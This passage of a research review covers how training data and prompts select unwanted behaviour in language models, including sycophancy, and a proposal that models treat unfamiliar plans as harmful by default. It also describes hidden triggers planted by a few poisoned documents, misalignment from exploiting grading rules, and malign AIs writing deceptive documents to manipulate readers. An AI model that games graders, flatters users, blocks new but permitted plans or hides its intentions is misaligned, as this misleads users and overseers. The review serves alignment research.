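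The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A questions only. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. In another version, which used years as labels, successive rounds of training on 2025 and 2026 questions improved the answers for those years but left accuracy on 2027 questions at zero.

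These experiments ended with reinforcement learning, so they do not show that prediction alone would produce the failure. The researchers also deliberately wrote the refusals into the data. The experiments do show that training can select a whole pattern of behaviour because one part of it fits. According to the formula above, further predictive training on correct answers to A questions should also favour Alice, including her refusals.

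Dearnaley's plan is to edit the documents that caused a failure. This would not have been enough in the experiment with correct maths solutions, where the failure occurred because the training data included no users who were mistaken. No existing document needed editing, and a developer would have had to work out what was missing.

### Whether a larger corpus would dilute the effect

These results may not carry over to pretraining, because the fine-tuning sets were small and contained little besides the odd answers. In a pretraining corpus, a few thousand such answers would be a tiny part of the data, and ordinary text would provide plenty of evidence for other explanations. Clarke and colleagues cite a supporting result from Simon Schrodi and colleagues, who found that subliminal learning almost disappeared when 25% of the data came from a model without the trait.

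Clarke and colleagues' own experiments suggest the opposite. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on examples that showed a trait and shared a distinguishing feature, usually a user called Michael. They then added clean examples of the same task without the trait or the feature. The table shows how often the trait appeared when they tested the models on unrelated questions that included the feature.

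| Trait | Examples that carry the trait | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 number lists by a model told to answer in German | 0% | 72.0%, with 100,000 clean lists |
| 19th-century persona | 600 outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9%, with 20,000 current bird names |
| Misaligned answers | Answers that exploit a grading rule | 6.7% | 15.7%, with 80% clean answers |

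In the first two experiments, the trait rarely or never appeared when the prompt contained another name. The lists contained no German words, and training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect. Training on twenty times as many lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The persona rates are less certain, because the researchers found that their automatic judge was lenient.

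Their explanation is that, without clean data, the model can't tell whether the trait belongs with the task or with Michael. It attributes the trait mainly to the task, and so shows no sign of it in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which leaves Michael as the better explanation. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael is:

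$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p is the number of examples that carry the trait, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 examples that carry the trait and no clean data, L is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding any number of unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3%.

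The experiments mostly agree with this. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model stopped answering in German. For misalignment, several general datasets had a small effect, with rates of 7.6% to 9.7%, and mathematics problems had no effect. However, the formula doesn't account for another model, Gemma 3 4B, which learned to answer in German without any clean data once it was trained on about 50,000 of the lists.

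Clean data therefore seems to stop a trait from spreading to every situation, but it can also tie the trait more firmly to one situation. In earlier work by Betley and colleagues, 90 examples of a persona changed a model's behaviour generally. When they added 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona appeared only in response to its trigger. The second model would look harmless in a test that never included the trigger.

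Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so none of this establishes what would happen there. A pretraining corpus contains an enormous amount of unrelated text, but also many close contrasts, such as the same kind of question asked on two different websites. The nearest evidence comes from Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 planted documents created a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data there was. This shows that a large corpus does not always dilute the effect of a small part of it, but those documents were a deliberate attack, and harmless ones might not have the same effect.

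On present evidence, the objection is strongest for general changes of persona. It is weaker for behaviour linked to a recognisable context, because the model may need the rest of the corpus to recognise that context. How developers test their data also matters. In the misalignment experiment, the model trained only on the examples with the trait misbehaved 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training, so a developer who tested those examples separately could easily have approved them.

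### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a method for training a model on examples that contain an unwanted behaviour without teaching it that behaviour. Developers add an instruction asking for the behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to make it a general habit. Unlike the quality labels that Korbak and colleagues used, this method doesn't require sorting good examples from bad.

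Tan and colleagues demonstrated this on Qwen2.5-7B with correct answers to mathematics problems, written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. After training, they gave the models unrelated questions and a prompt to be helpful and concise:

| Instruction during training | Answers in capitalised English | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
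| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

No training example was in capitalised English or ordinary Spanish, so the instruction determined whether the model kept the Spanish or the capitals. Removing the request to be concise from the prompt lowered the figure from 75% to 35%.

The same team reduced emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each training example. This worked for training data on insecure code, exploiting grading rules and unpopular tastes. The models still wrote insecure code or expressed unpopular tastes, but they rarely became misaligned in general. Prompts with the word "malicious" reduced misaligned answers almost to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

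Wichers and colleagues, who developed the method independently, used it on the model that had learned to agree with its users. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions afterwards, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the training task. Small changes in wording again had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

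Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing between prompts by measuring, before training, how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour. In four of their five tests, this measurement predicted how well a prompt would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth test used a base model, Qwen2-7B, which didn't follow the instructions to cheat on programming problems. Inoculation still reduced cheating in that model, which suggests that the method may be useful before a model has learned to follow instructions. Developers would then have to choose the prompt in some other way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with emergent misalignment, where prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

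A more basic limit of the method is that developers must know what they want to prevent. Few people would have guessed that a list of unusual tastes needed a warning about malice. Inoculation can also leave the behaviour in place, so that other prompts can bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could still produce misaligned answers from a model inoculated against insecure code. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more willing to misbehave on request.

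An inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. In the misalignment experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the clean training examples had a normal prompt, and the others had an inoculation prompt in which the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on this mixture, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, 4.5% under the normal prompt, and 9.5% under a different prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt.

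*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a change to standard inoculation for datasets in which most examples contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Developers set aside the few clean examples, repeat them under many different ordinary prompts, and inoculate only the rest. The paper reports that this leads to much less unwanted behaviour than standard inoculation and that models learn the wanted behaviour better.

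Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that distinguish one source of data from another, such as templates or tags that identify the model that wrote a text. In the German experiment, deleting the users' names from every example eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried. But they had inserted the names themselves, so they knew what to delete. In a corpus collected from the web, almost any difference of style, date or subject could have the same effect as the names.

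## How a prompt can select the wrong behaviour

In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a user's name or an inoculation prompt could bring out a trait that otherwise stayed hidden. Ordinary prompts can also select behaviour the user did not want, even if the model predicts its training data perfectly.

### Prompting as inference

Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as a kind of backward inference. A good predictor works out which states of the world would most probably have produced the text in the prompt, and then predicts what would come next in those states. The relevant states include who the author is, what sort of document it is and what the author is trying to do. Let h be one hypothesis of this kind, x the prompt and y a continuation. A perfect predictor then gives y the probability:

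$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, h), \qquad p(h \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h)\, p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(x \mid h')\, p(h')}$$

A hypothesis about what kind of document the prompt comes from has more weight if such documents are common and often contain text like the prompt. A real model only approximates this weighting and may not represent the hypotheses separately.

Suppose doctors write 5% of the answers on a health forum and are right 95% of the time, while other users are right 40% of the time. A perfect predictor of the forum would give correct advice in about 43% of its answers. Suppose the prompt then starts the answer with "As a doctor". If doctors begin 40% of their answers this way, and other users falsely begin 2% of theirs this way, the probability that the writer is a doctor rises from 5% to 51%. The predictor's advice would then be correct about 68% of the time.

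The prompt has helped, but nearly a third of the answers are still wrong. More medical knowledge would not correct them, because the model is predicting what someone on the forum would write.

It can also be hard to foresee what a model will infer from a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt reporting that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

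### Gopher's needless question

Shah and colleagues gave an early demonstration of a prompt selecting the wrong rule. They had the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher play a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking a user for the unknown values. The prompt began with a description of the computer, which could handle "zero or more unknown variables", would ask for any unknown values, and would give the result once it had them all. Ten example dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns.

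The researchers then tested expressions with between zero and three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. They measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. It performed well with one or three unknowns, neither of which appeared in the examples. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it generated the question "What's 6?" After the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer, 8.

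At least two rules fit the examples: "ask for each unknown value" and "ask for each unknown value, but always ask at least one question". Both predict every line of the ten dialogues equally well, so the dialogues don't change the odds between them. As with Alice's flights, more examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules, but one example with no unknown values would.

Shah and colleagues interpret the result as goal misgeneralisation, in which Gopher competently pursued the goal of questioning the user at least once. But Gopher was trained to predict text, and in all ten dialogues the computer asked a question before it answered, so another question may be the most likely continuation. The examples also give some reason to doubt the description above them. If each expression were equally likely to have zero, one, two or three unknowns, the chance that all ten would have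 two would be about one in a million.

On the other hand, the description explicitly covers expressions with no unknowns, and "What's 6?" is a strange question in any dialogue. No real document shows what the correct continuation would be. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the result can count as goal misgeneralisation on either reading, because the intended goal is the one the developers had in mind and a better prompt counts as quick tuning. But the readings suggest different remedies. If Gopher continued the pattern correctly, a more accurate predictor might do the same, and the developers would have to change the prompt.

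Gopher was much less capable than current models, so the experiment is better evidence of how this failure can happen than of how common it is now.

### Evidence that a pretender could also produce

The user in the forum example wanted to specify that a doctor was writing, but the prompt could specify only that the writer claimed to be one. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an *observation conditional*. They illustrate it with a model that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. A user can ask what is likely to happen next if the camera shows a diamond, but not if the diamond is really there. The camera could show a diamond that isn't there, because a thief might have put a picture in front of it.

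One demonstration used a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning. When the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed. When the prompt also labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. The second prompt selected documents that claim to solve the problem, whether or not they do. The output did not show whether the model had made its best attempt.

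One remedy is to add evidence to the prompt. To get a serious textbook on alignment rather than a parody, Hubinger and colleagues suggest a prompt in which the textbook stays online for several days, none of them 1 April, and receives detailed reviews and signed endorsements from researchers. Such evidence helps only to the extent that imitators are less likely to produce it. For example, if the odds that an answer comes from a real doctor rather than an impostor start at about 1 to 1, a technical detail that is five times as common in real doctors' answers raises them to about 5 to 1.

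Developers could also mark each training document with its web address and date, so that a prompt can request text from a reliable site. These marks are still only observations, which someone could have faked or got wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every mark in the training data genuine and making this as obvious to the model as possible. Users could then invent an address or date in a prompt, because the model would never have seen a false one.

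Future dates may be particularly unreliable. In preliminary tests, another GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. If a model treats text from the future as fiction, a prompt for research from 2050 will produce a present-day writer's idea of that research.

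Curated data can help with all of this. If developers removed every false claim to be a doctor from the forum, "As a doctor" would select only doctors, and 95% of the advice would be correct. But developers would need to recognise the false claims. The benefit would also be smaller for requests unlike any honest document in the corpus, because when the honest explanation for a prompt is very improbable, even rare alternatives have a large share of the weight. One alternative is that an AI wrote the text, which has its own dangers.

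### Labels for unfamiliar plans

Quality labels like those Korbak and colleagues put into their training text are a more direct way to select good behaviour. Each label is also an observation, because it records whether a classifier accepted a passage. On familiar text, "good" may be very close to what the developers meant. For a plan unlike the labelled data, the labels do not determine what "good" means. It could mean "this plan harms nobody" or "this plan contains nothing that people have recognised as harmful", and both meanings could fit all the existing labels equally well.

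SafeBeam, a search procedure from Maini and colleagues, discards continuations likely to lead to a warning tag. A commenter on *The Best Way to Align an LLM* asked what would happen when an AI using it considered a plan that nobody had ever thought of. Dearnaley replied that plans are either harmful or not, and that capable language models extrapolate such judgements much better than simple classifiers do. But he accepted that a model might misjudge a plan far enough from its training data, as a person might.

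He suggested teaching models to treat very unfamiliar plans as harmful until there is evidence they are safe. Developers could explain this rule many times in the pretraining text and include approving examples of AIs that follow it. This seems a sensible precaution, but the model would have to recognise which plans are unfamiliar, and that judgement might also fail in new situations. The rule would also block useful plans if they were new enough.

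The commenter replied that a model's ability to carry out new plans might extend further than its ability to label them. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the abilities of whoever takes it. People might trust an AI of human ability to email a politician in support of action on climate change. A much more capable AI might foresee that the email would put the politician off the subject, or distract them from regulating AI. An identical email could then deserve a different label.

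Dearnaley still considers a label safer than a score that a system tries to maximise, because a system asked for "good" text only has to produce something typical of the acceptable examples. This advantage is greatest when typical acceptable behaviour is enough for the task.

### Asking for a good outcome

Developers can also request good behaviour by specifying a good result. Decision Transformer trains agents by prediction alone, using recordings of past behaviour. The model learns to predict each action from the current situation and the total reward that the recorded agent went on to receive. Developers then specify a high reward and have the model take the actions it predicts.

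*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) explains why this can fail when chance affects the outcome. In its simplest example, an agent chooses between two gambles and a safe action that always gives a reward of 1. The recorded agents chose each action a third of the time. One gamble also gives a reward of 1 about half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that its average reward is −2.5.

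Suppose a developer asks for a reward of 1. Of the recorded agents who received exactly that, two-thirds had taken the safe action and one-third had taken this gamble and won. A perfect predictor therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

More data would not help, because the model's prediction is already correct. Prompting for a reward of 1 selects the gamblers who won and leaves out those who took the same action and lost.

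Paster and colleagues prove when this kind of request works reliably. Let s_t be the situation at time t, and let the history be all earlier situations and actions. A model trained in this way consistently achieves a requested outcome if and only if:

$$p(s_t \mid \text{history}) = p(s_t \mid \text{history}, \text{outcome})$$

Knowing the outcome must reveal nothing further about how chance events turned out. The gamble violates this condition because it wins only half the time overall but every time in the recordings that end with a reward of 1.

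Their remedy, ESPER, first sorts the recordings into groups. It trains the grouping to reveal as much as possible about the agent's choices but nothing that would help to predict the effects of chance. It then labels each recording according to its group's average reward, so a lucky gambler has the same label as an unlucky one. In these tests, the best possible average score was 1:

| Task | Best result when asking for a reward | Best result with ESPER |
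|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

According to Paster and colleagues, the usual benchmarks hide the problem because chance plays little part in them.

These were small games, but a text prompt can make a similar selection. If 1,000 people put all their money into one risky share, 5% of them might double it within a year, compared with only 0.5% of 1,000 cautious investors. A prompt for advice from someone who doubled their money in a year would then select 50 gamblers and 5 cautious investors, even if the corpus described everyone accurately. A developer who labelled plans "good" because they had turned out well would have the same problem. Averaging the results of similar attempts would help, but a corpus may contain few attempts at anything unusual.

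### Flattery in base models

A prompt can also include the user's opinion. If people in the training text tend to agree with whoever they are answering, a model trained only to predict that text could become *sycophantic*, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear.

Ethan Perez and colleagues tested language models for sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each test, a user gives a short biography, states a view and asks whether the assistant agrees with a related claim. Larger models agreed with the user far more often. The amount of reinforcement learning made little difference, and even large models without any were sycophantic.

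The blog post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) disputed how general this was. A base model has no information about the assistant in the dialogue, so there seemed to be no reason for it to predict agreement so confidently. On the questions about language research, where random choice would give 50%, OpenAI's base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time. Agreement did not increase with model size, but two models that OpenAI had trained further did agree with users.

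Perez suggested that the two analyses might have used different statistics, one averaging probabilities and the other counting how often the agreeable answer was more likely. nostalgebraist tried both and got similar results. Using the exact wording of Anthropic's prompt also made little difference, changing the two rates to 56.7% and 52.6%. A commenter measured 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Another commenter guessed that agreement depends on the training text and the prompt, since people agree with each other on some websites and argue on others.

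Recent results are closer to those of Perez and colleagues. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. One test used Perez's questions. Another measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argued for a wrong one.

| Model | Agrees with opinion: base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model | Gives up correct answer: base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
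|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% | 78.4% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.7% |

Most of the agreement with opinions was present before training on human preferences began. Supervised fine-tuning is predictive training, so avoiding reinforcement learning would not have prevented that agreement. On the second test, the base models were the most likely to give in.

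In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, and the other is giving up an answer when the user objects to it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families.

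All the base models showed deference. A professor's claim moved the answer further than a claim from a stranger who is almost always wrong, and later training largely preserved this order. This fits the account of prompting as inference, since in ordinary text an expert's claim is evidence about which answer comes next. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so a large part of the influence did not come from judging expertise.

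They also separated the strength of this influence from how strongly a model preferred its initial answer. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds by 2 towards a wrong answer. A base model that preferred the right answer by 1 will switch to the wrong one, but a fine-tuned model that preferred it by 3 will not, even though the claim influenced both equally. Further training strengthened models' preference for their initial answers, which can make them look less sycophantic than they are.

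The second behaviour was mostly absent from base models. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested usually kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In one family, the model from the supervised fine-tuning stage gave in most.

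This seems to conflict with the high rates that Yang and colleagues found in base models. But the users in that study gave reasons and citations as well as simple objections, and a base model may treat an argument as evidence, just as it may treat a professor's claim as evidence. The two teams also used different models and question formats, so the explanation is uncertain.

Differences in training data may account for some of the remaining disagreement. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 models through 741 stages of training. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They supplied the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree. They mainly measured how much the disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict,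 compared with a neutral remark.

In OLMo 3 7B, the increase grew from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions but training was still purely predictive. In Apertus 8B, the increase stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, even though the pretraining data included some instruction-style text. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was already present at the first stage the researchers could measure.

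Later training raised the average for some models and lowered it for others, typically by about 0.11. It had a much larger effect on which questions a model gave in on. For most models, the base version's behaviour under pressure poorly predicted where the finished model would give in, so a developer who tested only the base model could miss the questions on which users could talk the finished model out of a correct answer.

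## Predicting other AI systems and work beyond human ability

When a user asks a predictive model for work better than any person could do, the request is evidence about who wrote the answer. If the author is more likely to be an AI system than a person, an accurate predictor will write what that AI would probably have written. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the major dangers of relying on a predictive model, even one with no goals of its own.

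### When the likeliest author is an AI

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly involved a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields as AI systems improve. AI-written text is also growing more common online, so any given document is more likely to have an AI author, even before a user specifies its quality.

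The researchers give a small demonstration with a version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", the model wrote a short article about lost jobs and misuse, which ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author straight after the title, it gave the name Sophia. The article's text may have made an AI author more probable. But OpenAI had tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI, so the demonstration is weak evidence.

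A calculation with invented numbers shows how the standard a user asks for can change the predicted author. Suppose a model attributes 99% of documents on some subject to people, 0.9% to harmless AIs and 0.1% to malign AIs, which write to manipulate their readers. Half the documents by either kind of AI meet even the highest standard, but human documents that meet it become rarer as the standard rises. Bayes' rule then gives:

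| Human documents that meet the standard | Human author | Harmless AI | Malign AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.5% | 75.1% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

The malign share rises about twentyfold and then levels off. It levels off because almost all the remaining candidates are AIs, and a tenth of those are malign. Malign AIs could increase their share by publishing the kind of document that people ask predictors for. If all their documents met the standard, their share in the last row would be 18%.

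Hubinger and colleagues imagine a user who asks a model for a full solution to AI alignment dated one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one so soon, so the most probable explanation for such a document might be that a deceptive AI wrote a false solution to manipulate whoever asked for it. The model would not need to have seen any text by such an AI, only to represent the possibility that one exists. The model would not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since even a human researcher who tried as hard as possible to imitate a malign superintelligence would be a dangerous adviser.

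This makes the method least useful when malign AIs are likely, which is when people most need it. Predicting future research is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist by then, but in that case the future was probably going to be safe anyway. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, without some remedy, the method does not lower the overall risk.

### Keeping the predicted author human

Their main proposal is to have the model predict people, using prompts that make an AI author less likely. A prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories, AI research has stalled, or a nuclear war has left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for many years.

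A malign superintelligence might already exist and be able to fake whatever evidence the prompt describes. Suppose the model gives this a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the research a user wants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing by ordinary means. The ordinary explanation is then ten times as likely as the fake. If the user tries to exclude AIs by adding a nuclear war with a probability of 1 in 100, the ordinary explanation falls to 1 in 100,000, and the fake becomes ten times as likely as the ordinary explanation. These probabilities are the model's, and the user may not know them.

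Developers could reduce the starting probability by training only on older text, from a time when a superintelligence was less likely to exist, but they would lose a lot of useful data. If they included recent text and asked about an invented past, the training data would contradict the prompt, and the model might continue the prompt as fiction.

Another approach is to divide a research problem into parts and run the model separately on each, asking for only a little progress at a time. The runs have to be independent, because if a user fed the results of one into the next, the prompt would describe a year of research done overnight, which is even less likely to be human work. But using many runs also raises the chance that at least one will predict a malign author. If each run has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance across 100 runs is about 63%.

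Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model would never predict an AI author. Any AI-written document left in the data would be evidence that some authors are AIs, and a malign AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted. The approach also conflicts with the methods that worked best in the curation experiments, because both *Alignment Pretraining* and the work by Kutasov and colleagues added documents written by language models.

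Dearnaley proposes almost the opposite, which is to add examples of aligned AIs to the training text. In the invented example, raising the ratio of harmless to malign AIs in that text from 9:1 to 99:1 would cut the malign share in the last row from 10% to 1%. Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar remedy, a prompt stating that developers have adopted a safer way of building AI. They doubt it can be the main defence, because someone would first need a good idea of what that safer way is.

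They also discuss requiring the model to answer with proofs that a computer can check. Few useful answers can take that form, and a proof could still contain something that influences a human reader. Asking the model how to write a safe prompt is a smaller request than asking it to solve alignment, so a human could more plausibly have written the answer. The user still needs a reason to trust it.

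The remaining option is to ask the model for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompts might safely produce anything that a group of very capable people could do in good conditions over a period such as five years. They recommend trying increasingly demanding prompts and stopping when the quality no longer improves, because beyond that point a more demanding prompt would make the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the work. They expect the method to fail for tasks that no conceivable group of people could do.

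### How greater ability changes the persona

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger adds that a model's ability affects which personas it can portray successfully. He considers an aligned and a misaligned AI below human level, both with traits from fiction. He also considers an aligned and a misaligned superintelligent AI, both with traits based on the model's guess about how real superintelligent AIs would behave.

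A weak model will portray a superintelligent AI badly, so reinforcement learning on it will favour the fictional personas. As the model becomes more capable, its portrayals of a superintelligence get better at the tasks, and training begins to favour those instead. Hubinger thinks the blackmail in current tests comes from something like the fictional misaligned AI, whose misconduct is easy to spot. He expects the superintelligent misaligned persona to be much better at hiding its intentions.

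His argument is about reinforcement learning, but a demanding prompt could cause a similar selection in a model with only predictive training. This would matter for Dearnaley's plan because a model may learn little from stories about well-behaved assistants of roughly human ability about how a far more capable AI would behave. Developers could write stories about superintelligent AIs too, but they would have to guess what such an AI would do and how.

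### Predictions that affect their own accuracy

Some forecasts influence the events they describe. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a share price and investors who use the forecast to decide whether to sell.

Suppose investors sell if the model forecasts a more than 50% chance that the price will fall. If they sell, the price falls 95% of the time, and if they don't, it falls 10% of the time. Forecasts of 95% and 10% would both be accurate, because each leads investors to act in the way that makes it correct. Any other forecast would be wrong. Accuracy alone does not determine which of the two the model should give.

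A predictor that chose its forecast to minimise expected loss would forecast the fall. Its expected loss would be 0.20 nats, compared with 0.33 for the 10% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues worry more generally about a preference for predictable outcomes, since dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living ones, and a very predictable world is not usually a good one.

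People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if the forecast looked terrible. But this selection would favour predictable futures that merely look good to the forecast's readers, who may be poor judges of the distant future. A forecast can also come true even if everyone dislikes the outcome. For example, each investor who hears that a price will fall is better off selling, although all of them would have preferred it to rise.

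Predictive training does not determine whether a model will consider how its predictions affect the outcomes it predicts. The model's predictions had no effect on the text it learned from, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for considering such effects. Whether it does so depends on inductive bias, as with other cases missing from the data. Predicting only one token at a time doesn't remove the problem, because the forecast that brings about a predictable outcome also scores best when judged on its own.

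In a more extreme version, the model identifies the text in its prompt as its own earlier output. Any continuation would then correctly predict what the model writes next. Hubinger and colleagues worry less about this case because such a model would be useless and developers would have to correct it anyway.

One proposed solution is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. People would commit in advance to leaving some forecasts, chosen at random, unread, and would ask the model to predict what happens in those cases. In the share example, the only accurate answer would then be 10%.

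However, other AI systems might still anticipate the unread forecast and act on it. The model might also treat the convenient random number as a sign that someone had tampered with the generator. Asking only about past events would avoid any direct influence, if the model had the right information about the date. Training a model to ignore every effect of its predictions would be more general, but it is hard even to list all the ways a prediction can have an effect. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AIs at all, which is stricter than excluding only malign ones.

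### Agents inside simple explanations

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a stranger danger in a 2016 blog post. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter programs. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the weight of a string of bits x as:

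$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x^*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is a universal computer, the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next bit, the predictor divides the weight of the extended string by the weight of the string so far. Computers can approximate these weights but cannot calculate them exactly.

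Christiano argued that agents inside some of these programs could take control of the predictions. The argument has four steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes. Mark Xu's summary, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules but produces very complicated patterns.
2. Agents with preferences evolve in some of these universes and realise that someone elsewhere may be using the prior to make important decisions.
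3. The agents arrange for their universe to output the same data that this person has observed. Their program therefore predicts well and keeps its weight.
4. At an important moment, they change the output to influence the person's decision.

A dishonest program could be shorter than an honest one. If the data come from a camera, the honest program must specify the laws of physics and also which camera, on which planet, is recording. Agents looking for important decisions might find the camera themselves, so their program would not need to specify it. If this saved 20 bits overall, their program would have about a million times the weight of the honest one. Past data could not correct the error, because both programs would have predicted those data equally well.

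*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replies that hidden goals make a theory longer and less accurate. Ten extra bits of instructions for an agent would cut the theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and any interference by the agent with the theory's predictions would lower its probability further. This is a good reply if someone has to add the agent to an otherwise honest theory. It is less effective against Christiano's version, in which the agents evolve without being specified and predict accurately until they have a reason not to. The paper calls for more research on the problem.

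nostalgebraist, whose measurements of sycophancy appear earlier, questions whether the agents could do what the argument requires. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, he points out that agents inside a computer program cannot calculate the Solomonoff prior, since no program can. They could study only a practical approximation. But anyone who built a predictor for practical use would prefer programs that run quickly, and a program that has to simulate a universe full of irrelevant galaxies before it produces an answer is extremely slow. The agents could influence the ideal prior but not understand it well enough to use that influence, while they could understand a practical predictor but not influence it.

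A commenter replied that influence does not require a complete simulation. An expert who advises a government can often guess how officials will choose between advisers without simulating the whole government. The commenter also thought it reasonable to study the ideal case first and correct for the differences later. nostalgebraist answered that small departures from an ideal sometimes change a system's behaviour completely. He suspected this was such a case, because the ideal predictor contains agents who are calculating what that same predictor will do.

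In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gives the argument some credence because the Solomonoff prior does not account for the predictor running on a computer in the world it predicts. He still has many reservations. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi describes an AI adviser that calculates that it is probably in a simulation. It then predicts whatever the most likely simulators would show it, which gives them influence over people who follow its advice in the real world. He believes this probably won't matter in practice, at least in the intermediate term.

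nostalgebraist's point about speed seems especially relevant to language models. An ordinary transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, far too little to simulate a universe in which agents evolve. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned that a future model might use some very general method of searching for explanations, and that this search would include the possibility that its data come from a simulation. They would prefer a model to represent its data as the output of a specific, physical process of collection. They do not think prompts can ensure this, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation, and they expect that developers would need to examine the inside of the network.

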